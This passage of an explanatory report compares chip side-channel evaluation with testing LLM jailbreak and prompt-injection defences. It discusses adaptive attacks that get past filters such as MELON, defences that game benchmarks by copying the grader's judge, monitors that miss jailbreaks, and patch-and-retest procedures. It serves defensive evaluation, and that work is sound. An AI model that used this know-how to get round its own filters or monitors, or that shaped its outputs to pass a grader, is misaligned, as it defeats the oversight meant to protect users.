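Knowing a defence's design helped attackers in both fields, but it helped much more against chips than against AI models. Bronchain's neural networks never broke ANSSI's program without information about its masking, whereas the attack on MELON usually succeeded even without knowledge of the defence.

How each attack searches probably explains much of the difference. An attacker on a language model can try many wordings and keep the ones that work, and Nasr and colleagues report that their program came across inputs that passed MELON's check by chance. A neural network attacking ANSSI's program had to learn an unfamiliar multiplication from noisy measurements, and partial progress did little to help it learn the rest.

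Published work already makes this comparison in general terms. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) considers what computer security's rejection of secrecy as a defence means for AI. *A Marauder's Map* acknowledges that a secret design makes attacks harder, but says an adaptive attacker can overcome it. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give their human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system, much as happens in a worst-case evaluation of a chip.

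Companies have reasons to keep some details secret anyway. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that complex and partly secret safeguards have clearly protected users, but object that the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing those safeguards rigorously. Secrecy may be more useful to the developer of a hosted model than to a chip maker, because the developer can change a hidden detail if someone notices that it has leaked.

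### Passing a known test

Chips and AI models are most alike in that both can pass one test and remain open to other attacks. A masked chip can pass a first-order leakage test, and an image defence with obfuscated gradients can withstand a standard gradient attack. According to *A Marauder's Map*, this can happen by accident, because training a model on one kind of attack often stops that attack from finding new adversarial examples, while other attacks still can.

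Nasr and colleagues observe the same pattern in language models, where defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. They attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a defence fits the particular examples in a small dataset rather than the kind of attack they represent.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a workshop paper by Rando and colleagues, describes a way to pass that requires no understanding of attacks. Testers usually have a language model judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that contains a similar judge may score almost perfectly while missing all the harmful answers that the test's judge misses. In the extreme case, a defence that rejected every answer the test's own judge labelled unsafe would, by definition, get a perfect score.

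Passing a fixed set of tests is still stronger evidence for a chip than for an AI safeguard. Masking removes the leak that a first-order test is designed to detect, and a tester who reports the number of traces and the error rates can state how large a difference in averages the test would have detected. A filter that blocks 300 stored prompts may have learned to recognise only their wording, and no one can yet calculate how well it would block other prompts.

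### What counts as success

An attacker who has recovered a key can prove it by decrypting a message. An evaluator can also measure partial success by counting the candidate keys that remain. Rando and colleagues compare language models with image classifiers, but their argument applies at least as well to a comparison with chips.

They find that the problem is hard to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label, but an attack on a language model succeeds if the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Using another language model to judge the output is circular, because its judgment depends on the same missing definition. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

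Jailbreaks also have no natural limit. Researchers studying attacks on image models limit how far the attacker may change each colour value, so they all work on the same problem. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, which makes it hard to prove anything about a defence or to search automatically for the worst case. It isn't obvious which attacks should count, either. If a model repeats a harmful passage that the user supplied, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing.

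Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks shows how much success can depend on circumstances. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. The jailbreak is rated severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but zero today, when every scanner detects it, even though the model's output is essentially the same. A stolen key may also lose value over time, but the attack on the chip would still count as a success.

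The scale also has to cover cyber requests that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic sorts these into high-risk and low-risk groups, separate from prohibited and harmless uses. Its filters block many requests in the low-risk group as a safety margin, so a tester who gets past them may have obtained only ordinary defensive help. The developer and the tester can then honestly disagree about whether the safeguard failed.

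Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot must never give instructions for a bomb, whereas a classifier must answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways or ask for it in harmless pieces. Prompt injection is closer to key recovery because a tester can check whether an agent sent a private file to the attacker.

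### Predictable protection

With enough noise, designers who use masking can make a calculation close to the one Schneier describes for keys. They can count the shares, measure the noise and estimate roughly how much protection another share would add.

Adding filters to a language model is only superficially similar to adding protections to a chip. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent if they make the same mistakes. Even the 1 percent figure is misleading against an adaptive attacker, who searches for an attack that both filters miss instead of picking attacks at random.

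Judging from these cases, the underlying difference between chips and AI filters is who controls the uncertainty. A chip's noise comes from its physics, and the attacker can only average it out by collecting more traces. A filter without randomness makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, and the attacker chooses the input. Someone who finds a gap can therefore reuse it without repeating the search. White-box programs have the same problem because an attacker can record their values without noise.

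Rando and colleagues note that researchers could at least build certified defences for image classifiers, because the attacker's changes had a defined limit. They see little hope of equally principled defences for language models while harm and the set of permitted attacks both lack formal definitions.

Predictions about chips can fail too. Communications of the ACM reports that the layout of transistors often makes a chip emit more than designers predicted, and that formal methods don't model this. Modelling helped the software for Curve25519, a widely used elliptic-curve method, resist side-channel analysis, but in 2017 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found smartphone circuitry that leaked parts of its key. How well a defence works also depends on the kind of side channel. Cloudflare says that code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets stops practically all remote timing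 attacks, but that the same isn't true of attacks that measure power.

In both fields, the best attack found so far sets only an upper limit on how much effort the easiest possible attack would take. The designer of a masked chip can sometimes calculate a lower limit as well, but the developer of a language model has only the upper limit set by known attacks.

### Watching and repairing a hosted model

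A thief with a smart card can measure it in private for months, and the manufacturer can rarely change the chip. The developer of a hosted model sees every request, can retrain a filter and can close an account. This ability to monitor and respond to attacks is the biggest advantage AI developers have over chip designers, and a test of a frozen model doesn't measure it.

The best-known experiment on quick repairs is encouraging. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers used these to retrain a filter that screens prompts. Across three models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the attacks by 93.6 percent, to about one-sixteenth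 of what it had been. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

But Peng and colleagues generated the altered attacks in advance, so their test used a fixed set. Nobody studied the repaired filter and designed an attack against it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. In practice, a developer has to find the jailbreak among an enormous number of ordinary conversations or hear about it from someone else.

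*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a monitor for finding new jailbreaks. A moderation program first checks whether the model gave a harmful answer. If so, a language model separates the user's method from the harmful request, and the monitor tries that method on ten other harmful requests. If the method works reliably, it is a reusable jailbreak rather than an occasional failure of the model. This procedure takes too much computation to run on every input, so the monitor skips conversations whose answers look harmless. It will therefore tend to miss failed attempts, which might have given an early warning, and harmful answers that the moderation program doesn't recognise.

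Outsiders can report what the monitor misses if developers give them a way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

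Google has replied that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and Peng's results support them for known kinds of attack. Google's view is more plausible about the underlying weakness, which a new filter doesn't remove.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that a repair may not delay an experienced attacker for long. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 blocked the reported method, but Trajectory Labs had earlier needed only days to adapt a different method to updated filters.

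Red-teaming tests can include the developer's repairs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer who patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a prepared list of requests could use a new jailbreak on all of them before the first patch, while a real criminal might have time for only a few requests a day between other work. The proposed test therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after the red-teamer has completed as many requests as a criminal could in a day, whichever comes first. The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many requests that is, and a criminal with an automated agent might work faster.

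The developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for almost three weeks. It is hard to imagine doing that with millions of payment cards. But Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which users the export controls covered. Sun's attackers also exploit a service's inability to identify its users, since closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another without being recognised.

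None of this applies to a model that people have downloaded. The developer can't see how they use it, take it back or make them install a fix. An attacker with a downloaded model is also in a stronger position than a thief with a chip. Rando and colleagues point out that such an attacker can change the model itself as well as its input, which gives a tester many more possible attacks to consider. For downloadable models, the best of the five comparisons from cryptography is probably white-box encryption, which has a poor record.

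### Good uses of fixed suites

A fixed suite is good for checking whether an update has broken something. Developers can run the same prompts before and after each update and examine those whose results differ. Suppose a new version fails on 12 prompts that the old one blocked, and blocks two that the old one failed on. If the versions were equally strong and each changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. The developer would have good reason to investigate, even if the suite had 5,000 prompts and both versions blocked more than 99 percent of them.

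Such comparisons require the suite to stay the same. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that people otherwise can't tell whether a better result comes from a better model or a different selection of attacks. They want benchmark designers to sort attacks by how they work, put each one in exactly one category and take examples from every major category. Without such a scheme, well-known styles of jailbreak crowd out others, and developers may fit their defences to those styles.

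Their work builds on a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, which tests models on harmful requests, first in plain form and then with publicly known jailbreaks. The "Resilience Gap" is the drop in the share of safe answers between the two tests. A model that answers safely 97 percent of the time without an attack and 78 percent with one has a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap can mislead on its own, because a model that answers safely only 60 percent of the time in both tests has a gap of zero. MLCommons treats the benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring, not as a final score.

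Comparing models from different companies is harder. Jain and colleagues found that stored attacks work best against the model that originally failed, so a suite made from one company's failures would make its competitors' models look safer than they are. Maple and colleagues add that the grading program's accuracy varies between attacks and between models, so using the same grader can still bias the comparison. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update hosted models without announcing it, so a score may describe a system that no longer exists, whereas a chip evaluator can keep the chip that was tested.

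Both fields can also use a fixed suite to reject weak defences with little effort. A list of old jailbreaks can detect that a model has almost no safeguards, just as a leakage test can detect gross faults in a chip. A failure on a jailbreak suite is in one way stronger evidence than a failure on a leakage test, because the model has already produced an answer that somebody can read and judge, while a detected leak may turn out to be useless to an attacker.

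Auditors need tests that they can repeat and whose contents they can justify. ISO/IEC's leakage tests and the scheme by Maple and colleagues both meet this need better than a report that an expert tried hard and found nothing. But the scheme covers only single-message attacks, leaving out longer conversations and prompt injection, much as the leakage tests leave out higher-order attacks. An auditor can use either to confirm that a defence meets a known minimum, but needs an adaptive attacker to find out how far the defence exceeds it.
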